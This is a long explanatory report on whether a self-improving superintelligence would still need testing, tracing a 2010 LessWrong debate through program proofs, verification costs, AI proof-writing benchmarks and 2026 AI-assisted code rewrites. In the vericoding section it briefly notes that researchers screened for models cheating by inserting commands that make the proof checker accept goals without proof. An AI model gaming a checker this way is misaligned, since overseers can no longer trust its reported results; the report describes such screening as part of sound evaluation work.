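# Would a self-improving superintelligence still need tests, simulations and experiments?

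## The claim, where it was made, and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, very rapid rise in capability in which AI systems improve AI systems, the improved systems carry out the next round, and each round makes the next one faster or larger. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including its own replacement, which could then do the same. In the abstract of *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey summarized the theory as a prediction that ultraintelligent agents will repeatedly improve themselves.

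Writers now usually use *superintelligence* to mean a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and *recursive self-improvement* to mean the loop in which improved systems do the next round of improving. The loop alone is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. If each round brought half the gain of the previous one, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly, a prospect nicknamed "foom".

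Good's argument leaves open how the machine would find out whether a new design works. Human engineers mostly find out by testing the design, and thinking faster does not shorten a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine needs 12 months of thought to design its successor, that each successor thinks twice as fast, and that nobody tests anything. The design times are then 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, and any number of rounds fits inside two years. If every round also needs a month of testing, however fast the machine thinks, ten rounds take about 34 months, and the process can never run faster than one round a month.

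In 2010, rhollerith, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that simulations and the like "almost certainly become obsolete" after an intelligence explosion, because a superintelligence would have better ways to learn what it wanted to know. In this report, the *obsolescence claim* is that hardly anyone or anything would still use testing and simulation after an intelligence explosion.

### Testing, simulation and deduction

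*Testing* means running a program or device on chosen inputs and observing what it does. *Simulation* means running a model of a system, step by step, to see what the system would do. Using the *deductive method* means establishing a property by reasoning from a description and stated assumptions, without running anything. An engineer can test a wing by flying it, or simulate it by computing the airflow over it moment by moment. She can also try to deduce, from its shape and the equations of airflow, that it will lift a given weight at every speed above some minimum. For programs, testing and simulation are nearly the same, because an exact step-by-step model of a program is another copy of it.

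Deduction can cover cases that are too numerous to test. A program that adds two whole numbers of 64 binary digits each has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Any practical test therefore covers almost none of them. But someone who reads the program can show in about a page that it carries digits correctly in every position, and that reasoning applies to every pair.

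A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do and under which conditions. A *correctness proof* shows that the program meets its specification on every permitted input, and checking such proofs by machine is part of formal verification. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, which became a motto for those who favour deduction over testing. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (2016) recounts that people often quote him to present verification as the ideal and testing as a necessary evil, accepted because full verification usually costs too much. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* defends testing on grounds of cost, since a little testing may find a real bug while a little verification gains hardly anything. It adds that a proof shows conformance to a specification, which may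 itself be wrong.

### The exchange under "Dreams of AIXI"

The thread began on 30 August 2010, when Jacob Cannell, a software engineer, published *Dreams of AIXI* on LessWrong to argue that readers probably live inside a computer simulation. The post drew 143 comments. Cannell started from AIXI, the model of an ideal reasoner in Marcus Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It weights a program of *l* bits by 2^−*l*, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much, and it uses the weighted programs to predict what would follow from each possible action. Hutter argued that such an agent behaves optimally in any computable environment. He also pointed out that AIXI itself can't be computed, and built a modified version that can.

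Cannell argued that simulation is the core of intelligence, because AIXI predicts the world by running programs that reproduce it. He saw human thought as one rough way of simulating the world. He expected minds to run more simulations, in finer detail, as they grow more powerful, until the simulations contain conscious beings. He told a sceptical commenter that engineers already work this way. The designers of a computer first imagine it, then model it roughly, then model it nearly down to the molecule, and finally build prototypes.

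The step from AIXI to real minds is weak because AIXI has unlimited computing power and doesn't need to economise, as any machine that could be built would. One commenter said that without infinite computing power, an agent would always do better with a more efficient algorithm. Cannell conceded that AIXI is "a dumb algorithm" and expected future intelligences to use approximations. These ranged from detailed physics to statistical shortcuts learned from data, and he continued to call all of them simulation.

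The remark that provoked rhollerith came further down, in a discussion of a moral worry. If predicting a person accurately enough means running a copy of that person, a superintelligence might create and destroy conscious beings by thinking about them. Yudkowsky had proposed looking for a test that would identify computations that are certainly not persons, so that an AI could run only those. Cannell thought this was hopeless because, he wrote, the only way to know fully what a program will do is to simulate all of it, which amounts to making a copy.

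Rhollerith did not dispute that sentence, but he did dispute that anyone would need to know *fully* what a program will do. He called the chance that a sufficiently intelligent agent ever would "negligible". Someone interested in a chess program wants to know that it does not persist in illegal moves and that it wins or draws as often as possible. Someone interested in a program that keeps bank balances wants to know that it rejects unauthorised transactions, keeps an audit trail of every transaction, and never creates or loses money. Both lists are short, and someone can check these properties by reading the program, without running it.

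He then addressed an objection based on Rice's theorem, by which no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Rhollerith answered that programmers choose programs they can analyse, rather than drawing them at random from all possible programs. If they write the proof and the program together, they avoid the programs for which the theorem would be a problem.

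Rhollerith argued that programmers spend so much of their time testing because too few people have the skill to write correctness proofs. If enough people did, every program could come with a proof, and nobody would need to test or debug. He thought humans were too few and too ill suited to the work, but that superintelligences would not share this limitation and so "will almost never resort to testing and debugging" programs, whether they wrote them or found them. He said he had reached this view by studying research that John McCarthy, Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Dijkstra began in the 1960s, in which programmers derive a program and its proof together.

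He also argued that simulation had already lost importance over the decades as people learned more productive ways to use computers. His example was statistical machine learning, which "does not involve the simulation of anything". This argument has aged badly. Developers train a neural network by running it on examples over and over, and they learn what it can do largely by trying it out. Machine learning has also produced the programs that people are least able to understand from their text. Part of the disagreement was over words, since Cannell counted learned statistical shortcuts as a kind of simulation and rhollerith counted them as an alternative to it. On the definitions above, a learned shortcut that goes straight to the answer is neither a simulation, because it does not go through the steps, nor a deduction, because it proves nothing.

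Rhollerith's claim was narrower than some of his opponents thought. He accepted that designers need simulation today, to keep costs down and because most of them cannot use the alternatives. He gave a probability of about 0.9 that the usual methods would stay in heavy use for as long as civilisation relies on human designers, and said he would not invest in a company that sold correctness proofs. When someone remarked that humans would need debuggers indefinitely, he replied that he had never said otherwise. He wrote that a superintelligence probably also has techniques that involve neither proving nor running, though he would not want to have to imagine them. For predicting other agents he expected "causal modeling", which yields the relevant features of an agent's behaviour but not all of it. Intelligent programs would still run, but a superintelligence would not run a copy of one to see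 what it would do.

### The first replies

Cannell first answered that the claim failed even for present engineering. The makers of a graphics chip with three billion transistors have to simulate it in detail and eventually build it. Software developers can learn something about a program by other means, but eventually they have to run it. Cannell suggested that if rhollerith had a better way, he should start a company. This answer didn't address rhollerith's claim, as he pointed out, because he had granted the need for simulation today and was talking about a later time.

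The next reply, from Cannell, was more relevant. He argued that some resource requirements do not depend on how clever the reasoner is. A perfect simulation of a physical system, he said, needs a quantum computer with at least as many quantum bits as the system itself, and at least as much energy and time. He concluded that nobody can be completely certain a thing will work until somebody builds it. Another commenter noted that building it does not bring certainty either, since a tester can rarely try every input. This weakens both men's positions a little. The finished object is not the final proof Cannell took it to be, and engineers who test are usually content with much less than certainty, so they may not need a method that delivers it.

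The two needed several more rounds to find out what they disagreed about. Cannell said he had always meant a system's behaviour on particular inputs, never over all possible ones. An aircraft designer wants to know how the plane flies in one situation it will actually meet, say at 20,000 feet, and someone writing a rendering program wants to know what picture it produces for one particular scene. Cannell thought covering every input must take more work than covering one. The adding program is a counterexample, because one page of reasoning covers all 2^128 cases. But that page gives only the general rule. Anyone who wants the sum of two particular numbers still has to add them, and rendering a picture takes far more calculation. Rhollerith accepted that no general method predicts a program's output faster than the program produces it. That limit applies to complete outputs and leaves open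 how little work someone might need to learn a single property.

Cannell also gave a reason for wanting the complete output. With a perfect simulation of a rival chess program, he could write a program that beats it every time, and people who can predict the minds of others have the same kind of advantage over them. An opponent may want to know a program's actual next move, whereas a short list of properties is enough for someone who wants to rely on the program. This is Cannell's best example against rhollerith, because the motive it gives for full prediction would not weaken as intelligence grew, and might well strengthen.

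Another commenter objected to the whole approach. He wrote that testing is far more comprehensive and effective than trying to prove what a program can do, and that if the world had more programmers, they would write more programs instead of proving irrelevant facts about ones already tested. "There really is no substitute for testing," he wrote. He gave no argument that this would still hold for a much better reasoner, but he had a point that people with the skill to write proofs could use it for other work. Rhollerith offered ten dollars to anyone who could break a short program he had never run, and a user called wnoise quickly broke it just by reading the code. Soon afterwards rhollerith left the discussion, saying that nobody else was taking his side or voting for his comments.

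In another branch of the same thread, Cannell applied his view to self-improvement. He estimated that he spent 30 to 50 per cent of his working day waiting for computers to compile code and move data. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than he did, on the same machines, would spend a thousand times longer, by its own clock, waiting for its code to compile. It could read everything about its own design and write improvements quickly, but it would then have to compile and test them, with the added complication that it would be testing its own brain. People who study AI progress now use the term *experimental compute* for the computing power spent on running trials of new AI methods, as opposed to thinking them up. Cannell assumed that the tests must take place, which rhollerith denied. But even if rhollerith was right, the AI would still have to compile its code, because even a program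 with a perfect proof has to be compiled before anyone can use it.

### The argument in five premises

Spread over a dozen comments, rhollerith's case comes to this:

1. *Few properties matter.* Whoever takes an interest in a program wants to know whether it has a short list of properties, and hardly ever needs its complete behaviour.
2. *Those properties follow provably from the design.* Designers can choose designs for which the proofs exist, so the general impossibility results do not stand in the way.
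3. *Only lack of skill stops people from working like this now*, and a superintelligence would have the skill.
4. *Reasoning is cheaper than running.* For the same knowledge, working it out costs a superintelligence less than a test or a simulation would.
5. *The same holds beyond ordinary programs*: for physical designs, for other minds, and for the system's own successors.

He argued for the first three premises at some length. Together they show at most that a superintelligence *could* do without testing its programs. Premise 4 is needed to show that it *would*, and he supported that premise only with the assurance that "much better ways" would almost certainly exist. He did not compare the effort each method would take. The premise is plausible for the adding program, where exhaustive testing takes longer than the age of the universe. It is doubtful for a program that runs in a thousandth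 of a second and whose owner wants to know one output. Even a reasoner with unlimited skill at proof would run that program, because running it is the easier way to get the answer.

The fifth premise is partly a reconstruction. Rhollerith spoke of "a digital design like a microprocessor", however complicated, and said that agents would almost never simulate other agents. He was thinking particularly of a superintelligence able to improve its own source code, which is a form of *self-modification*, a system's change to its own code, weights or surrounding software. He did not discuss drugs, new materials or aircraft; Cannell introduced the aircraft. But an intelligence explosion that changed anything outside computers would involve such things, and the obsolescence claim in its general form has to cover them. The analogy with programs is also weakest for them. A program's text completely describes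 what the program does, given a machine that executes it faithfully, but nobody has such a description of a liver. The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence could make up for that lack by thought alone.

### How strong a conclusion?

The obsolescence claim has three versions, and people who argue about it often defend one and attack another. The strongest is that a superintelligence would *never* need a test. A single counterexample refutes this version, and rhollerith did not hold it, since nearly every sentence in which he stated his view includes the word "almost". He held the second version, that a superintelligence would need tests *rarely*. This requires the five premises to be true of most of the designs it cares about, with few exceptions. The third version is only that it would need tests *less than people do today*. This follows if premises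 2 and 4 hold for a fair share of the things engineers now test, and Cannell could have accepted it without giving up any of his examples. A chip designer who proved most of the logic correct, simulated the rest and built one prototype instead of five would already support it.

"Less" can also mean either a smaller share of designs tested or fewer tests in total. If people test every design they make, and a superintelligence tests one in a thousand but produces a million times as many designs, the superintelligence tests a smaller share but runs a thousand times as many tests. Rhollerith's words concern the share. How fast an intelligence explosion could go also depends on whether any of the remaining tests must finish before the next round of improvement can start. In the example with invented numbers, a single month-long test in each round limited the process to twelve rounds a year.

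## Proving that a program works without running it

The research that convinced rhollerith began with Robert Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), which attached a statement about the variables to each arrow of a program's flowchart. Floyd then showed for each box that if the statement on the way in is true, so is the statement on the way out. Proving this for every box proves that the statement at the exit is true whenever the program gets there. Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) dropped the flowchart and gave a rule of inference for each kind of instruction, so that a proof could follow the program's text. Computer scientists call this approach axiomatic semantics, or Hoare logic.

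### Preconditions, invariants and termination

A *Hoare triple*, {P} C {Q}, is the claim that if statement P is true before a piece of code C starts, and C finishes, then statement Q will be true afterwards. P is called the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*. The triple {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is correct, because adding one to 3 gives 4. If C leaves Q true, and Q is the precondition of a second piece of code, D, then D's postcondition will be true after D finishes. A proof about a long program can therefore be a chain of short proofs about its parts.

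Proofs about loops need a *loop invariant*, because the number of repetitions often depends on the input. This is a statement that is true before the first pass and that each pass keeps true. By induction, it is still true after the last pass, however many there are. But a triple can hold even if the program never finishes, so the proof also needs a *termination argument*. This usually involves finding a whole number that shrinks on every pass but can't fall below zero.

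Dijkstra made this a way of writing programs as well as checking finished ones. In the 1970s he taught programmers to start from the postcondition, derive an invariant from it, and then look for instructions that keep the invariant true. Suppose the task is to add up n numbers, a[0] to a[n−1]. The postcondition is that `total` equals the sum of all n. A weaker statement is that `total` equals the sum of the first i numbers, with i somewhere between 0 and n. It is easy to make this true at the start, by setting `total` and i to 0, and it turns into the postcondition once i reaches n. So it will serve as the invariant, and it nearly dictates the loop:

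```
total := 0;  i := 0
while i < n:
    total := total + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

Each pass adds the next number and raises i by one, which keeps the invariant true. The whole number n − i shrinks each time, so the loop ends. The programmer finishes the program and its proof together.

### The ten-dollar program

The program for which rhollerith offered his ten dollars does the same job in the language Scheme. He had said that it would halt and return the right sum for any list. Scheme builds a list out of pairs. Each pair holds one item and a pointer to the rest of the list, and the last pair points to the empty list, `'()`. The function `car` fetches a pair's item and `cdr` fetches the rest. Slightly tidied, the program is:

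```
(define (sum xs)
  (cond ((equal? '() xs) 0)
        (else (+ (car xs) (sum (cdr xs))))))
```

The program defines the sum of the empty list as 0, and the sum of any other list as its first item plus the sum of the rest. It calls itself instead of using a loop, so the proof uses induction on the length of the list instead of a loop invariant. The claim to prove is that for every whole number n, the program halts on any list of n numbers and returns their sum.

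- *Length 0.* The list is empty, so the first test succeeds and the program returns 0, which is the sum of no numbers.
- *Length n + 1, assuming the claim for length n.* The list is not empty, so the program takes the second branch. `car` gives the first number and `cdr` gives a list of n numbers. By assumption the inner call halts and returns the sum of those n. The program adds the first number to it, which gives the sum of all n + 1, and halts.

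The claim holds for 0, hence for 1, hence for 2, and so on for every length.

Wnoise broke it with a circular list. A Scheme programmer can make one by redirecting the pointer in the last pair to the first pair. The smallest is a single pair that holds the number 1 and points to itself. To sum it, the program must add 1 to the sum of the rest, but the rest is the same pair, so the program never reaches an empty list.

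The induction contains no mistake. A circular list has no length, so a claim about lists of every length n doesn't apply to it. The proof assumes that the list is finite, a condition rhollerith had left out of his offer, and adding it repairs the offer completely. He made an equivalent repair by specifying a version of Scheme without circular lists. He could have disputed the bet, because the Scheme standard defines a list as finite, but he called the counterexample a nice catch.

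Rhollerith pointed out that neither of them had run anything. This is a fair point, because a tester who tried only ordinary lists would never have found the flaw. But he was arguing publicly for careful reasoning, with his own money at stake, and still overlooked a condition on a one-line program.

Neither of them mentioned a second mistake. The program, as rhollerith posted it, tests for an empty list with a function called `equal`, but standard Scheme has no function of that name; it has `equal?`. On a standard system, the program would have stopped with an error message at its first test, whatever list it was given. Both people were reading the program for its meaning and missed this. A machine that checks proofs against the exact text would have rejected it immediately, which is one reason why people who verify programs seriously do not rely on proofs that only humans have read.

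### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved the halting theorem: no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program would eventually halt on that input. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D would then loop forever if H's output was "halts", and halt if it was "doesn't halt". When D is given its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H can't exist.

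Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program has one such property, that of adding up lists. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, one could write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then adds up the list it was given. The new program adds up lists exactly when M halts on w, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

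Both theorems are about a single procedure that must work for all programs. Neither prevents anyone from proving that one particular program adds up lists, as the induction above does, so Rhollerith is right to reply that designers pick programs they can understand. A language can enforce this habit. Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checkable proofs, normally rejects a function that calls itself unless it has a proof that the function terminates.

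Restricting the choice of programs has a drawback, however, and part of it is unavoidable. Any language in which every program halts leaves out some programs that would also have halted, including an interpreter for the language itself. To see why, number the language's programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider the task of taking a number n, running program n on the input n, and adding one to the result. This task always finishes, but no program in the language does it, because program n's answer on the input n is one less. Ordinary software rarely needs the programs that are left out.

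The burden that proof places on programmers varies a great deal in practice, and the programming language Rust is a mild case. Its compiler accepts ordinary ("safe") code only if it can establish from the text that, for example, no part of the program uses a piece of memory after another part has released it. This is in effect a small automatic proof of one useful property. The compiler also rejects some programs that would have behaved correctly, so the language has `unsafe` blocks in which programmers take over part of the responsibility. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 4 per cent of the Rust code in Bun, a large and widely used system for running JavaScript, sits inside such blocks, mostly single lines that deal with components in the older languages C and C++.

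Neural networks are a severe case, because training takes no account of whether anyone can analyse the result. A designer who insisted on analysable programs would, for now, have to give up the best programs for translating text or recognising faces, as well as the language models that write proofs. Rhollerith's reply is therefore weaker for neural networks. It is also weaker for programs that a superintelligence *found*, which he meant it to cover, because somebody else chose those programs. A partial solution open to him is to have a program that nobody understands deliver each answer with a proof, which a simple checker that people do understand can accept or reject. This works wherever someone can state exactly what a right answer is, which is possible for sorting but not for recognising faces.

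### What proofs cost people

According to premise 3, only a lack of skill stops people from proving all their programs correct. Existing verified systems show how much skilled work such proofs take. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all the others on a computer may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) reports that the proof for its 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. About nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of the program.

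At that rate, a proof for the 535,496 lines that the JavaScript system had before its translation would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Few software companies would pay for that when an update can repair most bugs. Chip makers have more reason to, because they can't fix silicon with an update, and rhollerith noted that microprocessor designers were already using correctness proofs heavily in 2010.

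*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation as rhollerith for the rarity of proofs elsewhere: verification takes far more human labour than programming. Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), gives it too. Verified kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries are in use, but each took experts a great deal of effort. If labour is the only obstacle, proofs should spread once verification needs much less of it, and the amount needed has been falling quickly since 2025.

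### Proofs written by AI

Bursuc and colleagues coined the term "vericoding" for having a language model write a program and its correctness proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. One specification is for a program that adds two binary numbers. Its precondition is that each input is a string of zeros and ones, and its postcondition is that the result is also such a string and its value is the sum of the inputs' values. The model gets only the specification and writes the code and the proof, which a checker accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually up to five times in all. The researchers also screened for cheating, such as inserting a command that makes the checker accept the goal without proof.

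At least one of nine models available in 2025 succeeded on 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model succeeded on 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent. Dafny and Verus hand most of the small logical steps to an automatic solver, while Lean requires the author of a proof to supply more of them. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models also did badly in Lean because their training in it had been mostly on mathematics. The models had little trouble writing the programs but struggled with the proofs. On an older and easier task, where the program is given and only the proof is missing, the success rate in Dafny had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in just over a year.

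In 2026 Yao ran new tests in Lean on 423 of the better specifications. Under the old procedure, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent of them, only slightly more than the 22.5 per cent GPT-5 had solved on the same set the year before. Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts, and search Lean's library of known theorems. It solved 60.3 per cent with ten calls to the model per specification and 95.0 per cent with fifty. GPT-5.4 solved 87.1 per cent of the hardest group, 62 problems in arithmetic on very large numbers, of which the nine models tested in 2025 had together solved only 12.9 per cent.

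The ten-call run cost about 65 dollars, or 15 cents a specification, assuming a favourable price for repeated text. That is almost nothing compared with half a working day per line. But the comparison makes the machine look better than it should, because most of these programs are under 100 lines long and stand alone, whereas the parts of a kernel depend on one another and the proof has to account for those dependencies. Yao considers the benchmark nearly exhausted for strong models and calls for harder benchmarks taken from modern code.

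AI has gone further in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof came with a version for the Lean proof checker, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse*. Finding and formalising such a proof is harder than anything in the vericoding benchmark, so it is difficult to argue that a lack of cleverness will keep AI from producing proofs about ordinary programs.

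These systems work somewhat differently from how rhollerith imagined, because they find proofs by trial and error. In its first ten calls on a problem, GPT-5.4 typically searched the library about 17 times and submitted three or four attempts to the checker, using the error messages to write the next attempt. The model found out whether its reasoning was sound by running the checker repeatedly, without anyone running the program itself.

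### How engineers checked the rewrites of 2026

In 2026, several companies had AI agents translate very large programs from one programming language into another. The best documented case is Bun, the JavaScript system mentioned above. Sumner, its creator, supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time as they translated Bun from Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do this by hand. Nobody could have carefully read a million new lines of code in 11 days, so he needed some other reason to trust them.

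His main reason was Bun's test suite, which is written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old program and the new one. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. Afterwards the team set up continuous fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it endless automatically generated inputs. By the time he wrote, the fuzzing had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 corrections.

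Some of the checking was done by reasoning. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors on its first full pass, all detected from the text alone. Before any test could run, at least two other copies of Claude also read every change. They saw only the change, without the author's explanation, and were told to assume it was faulty. One of them noticed that a piece of code would release memory that another component was still using and would later release again. The code had compiled and looked plausible. The reviewer had done what wnoise did to the Scheme program, and such reviewers can now do it for every line of a large system.

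Sumner reports no correctness proof, and these checks together still missed 19 known faults, which have since been repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary action was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the released version of a program, so the action ran on the developers' machines but not on the users'. A proof based on an exact description of how Rust behaves would have exposed this fault, as would a test of the released version that happened to use the affected feature.

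GitHub followed the same pattern when it translated the software that runs its Copilot agent into Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, judged that a rewrite of that size would have been impractical before AI agents. The project produced more than 800,000 lines in about fourteen and a half weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated tests and human review as the checks, spread over 128 batches of changes.

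None of these teams asked for proofs, although models had become very good at writing them. One explanation is that the programs are thousands of times longer than those in the benchmark, and perhaps the teams would choose differently in a year or two. *RustAssure* (2025) describes a method between testing and proof for translations from C to Rust. It starts from the premise that ordinary tests miss large parts of a big program. The system runs the old and new code on symbols instead of particular numbers and compares the resulting formulas, so one comparison can replace a great many ordinary tests.

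The other explanation is that a proof needs a specification, and these programs had none. Getting better at proof wouldn't change that. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit AI agents because the old program serves as the specification, but adds that the agents miss its hidden behaviour. Requiring the new program to give the same output as the old one on every input would make the specification precise, but Bun's team didn't want that. The new version corrects 128 bugs that a program provably matching the old one would have kept.

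Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the same difficulty at a company that had the skill to write proofs. The program handles customers' requests to Claude, and Claude wrote a first version of its core in about a week. Finding grounds to trust that version was the hard part, because users of a running service come to depend on quirks that no test covers, and it is hard to write a definition of "correct" that includes them all. Anthropic therefore used the old program as the standard, and teams of Claude agents found and removed the differences between the old program and the new one. Premise 3 needs amending to cover such cases. People often lack an exact statement of what they want proved, as well as the skill to prove it, and a superintelligence that took over their programs would have to get that statement from somewhere.

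## What a correctness proof leaves out

A correctness proof can't establish that the specification expresses what people wanted, or that the real machine behaves as the proof assumes. Critics of program verification made both points in the 1970s and 1980s, before anyone had verified a large system. These points matter to the claim that a superintelligence would make testing obsolete, because engineers mostly discover such mismatches by testing.

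### The objections of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians simplify it and use the result. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs could not get this kind of scrutiny, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them voluntarily, and that they would therefore never give anyone confidence in a program.

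Programs have since taken over the checking of proofs from human readers. De Millo and colleagues had considered that possibility and predicted that the checker would always output "NOT VERIFIED" for any program of realistic size. The machine-checked proof of the seL4 kernel proved this prediction wrong. Lipton (2019) took the title *a polemical overreach* from a scholar who wanted to keep De Millo and colleagues' paper out of an anthology of classics.

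Their objections about specifications have held up better. A requirement begins as an informal wish and ends as a formal text, so at some point a person has to take a step without a formal rule to follow. The text can also be enormous. They noted that the French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates. Programmers also normally adjust the program and the specification to each other as they work, so the two are no longer independent and their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) supporting the paper, someone with ten years' experience of statistical software divided faults into bugs and mistakes in the specification, and a correctness proof can rule out only the bugs.

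Turning what we want into a formal specification is hard even for small problems. Davis (2018), in *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics*, tried to formalize an old puzzle. Two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at 75 and 25 miles an hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 150 miles an hour, and the solver must find how far the bird flies before the trains collide. The trains meet after an hour, so the answer is 150 miles. Stating the puzzle in formal logic took Davis two pages of symbols and some hours of work, even though he had thirty years of practice. The words "flies back and forth" alone became two long formulas. For a complex program, he observes, a complete specification is almost as long as the program and much harder to understand.

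The philosopher James Fetzer raised the objection about machines in *Program Verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are logical structures. But a running program is a physical process, and he held that no deduction can guarantee how a physical process will turn out. Ten researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that people were already verifying compilers, operating systems and chips. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised one. He said that a proof is conclusive about an abstract structure, but that what people infer from it about a physical machine is not conclusive.

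Fetzer was right about this, but verification is still useful. Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and that these theorems predict eclipses very accurately. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification lets people abandon testing altogether. Hardly anyone who verifies programs for a living claims that, but rhollerith came close when he wrote that superintelligences would "almost never" test.

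### Where verified programs failed

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a fault in binary search, which finds an item in a sorted array by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the item. Jon Bentley had proved and tested a version with this fault in his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986). Bloch's own version had the same fault and had been in Java's standard library for about nine years. Both calculated the middle position as (low + high) / 2. This is correct for mathematical integers, but Java's ordinary integers can't exceed 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, their sum wraps round to about −1.8 billion, and the program looks for an entry at position −0.9 billion. The fault can appear only in arrays of about a billion entries or more, which nobody had in 1986. Bloch suggested a correction for C, but a reader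 later showed that the C standard didn't guarantee that it would work either.

Bentley's tests could not have exposed the fault, because no array he could try was large enough. A proof checker that used Java's actual arithmetic would have rejected the line. So the case is mostly evidence against proofs that assume a simplified model of the machine. Bloch concluded that programmers need to test a program as well as prove it correct.

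Machine-checked proofs have the same weakness wherever verified code meets unverified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each system had a machine-checked proof. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

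| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Protocols that the proofs covered | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs in the proven systems is impressive, because these protocols are hard to program and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in established systems that had no proofs. The connecting code failed in ordinary ways. One system was written as if a single network read would always deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived. It also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data.

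The faults in the specifications did no immediate damage, but they left the proofs weaker than they looked. One system correctly ignored duplicate requests, so a repeated request to add one to a counter would not add two, but its specification did not mention this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. Two of the faults in the tools were worse in principle, because they could make a verifier accept incorrect programs.

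Proving more of the code correct would have prevented some of these bugs. The researchers estimated that verifying the communication code would have removed about half of the bugs in the connecting layer, and the system with the least unverified code had no bugs in that layer. They also built testing tools that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's correctness proof takes for granted. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as described and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing leaks, in which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. For some processors, the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler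 is correct, because a tool checks the compiler's output against the original code. The seL4 developers think that proofs could in theory eventually replace all these assumptions. Even then, some assumptions about the physical world would remain, and people would have to check them by other means.

The project still tests its verified kernel. Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, told Paulson that the tests cover unverified code and the kernel's use with other software. They also measure speed, which a proof of correct results does not cover, and check that the functions the kernel offers to other programs are the ones its developers intended. Because the kernel provably meets its specification, this last check is a test of the specification.

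### A fault that years of use had missed

Deduction has also exposed a fault that testing and heavy use had left unexplained. Tim Peters designed the sorting method TimSort for Python in 2002. Java and Android adopted it, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of machines running it well into the billions. When they and four colleagues tried to prove Java's version correct, they failed because it contained an error.

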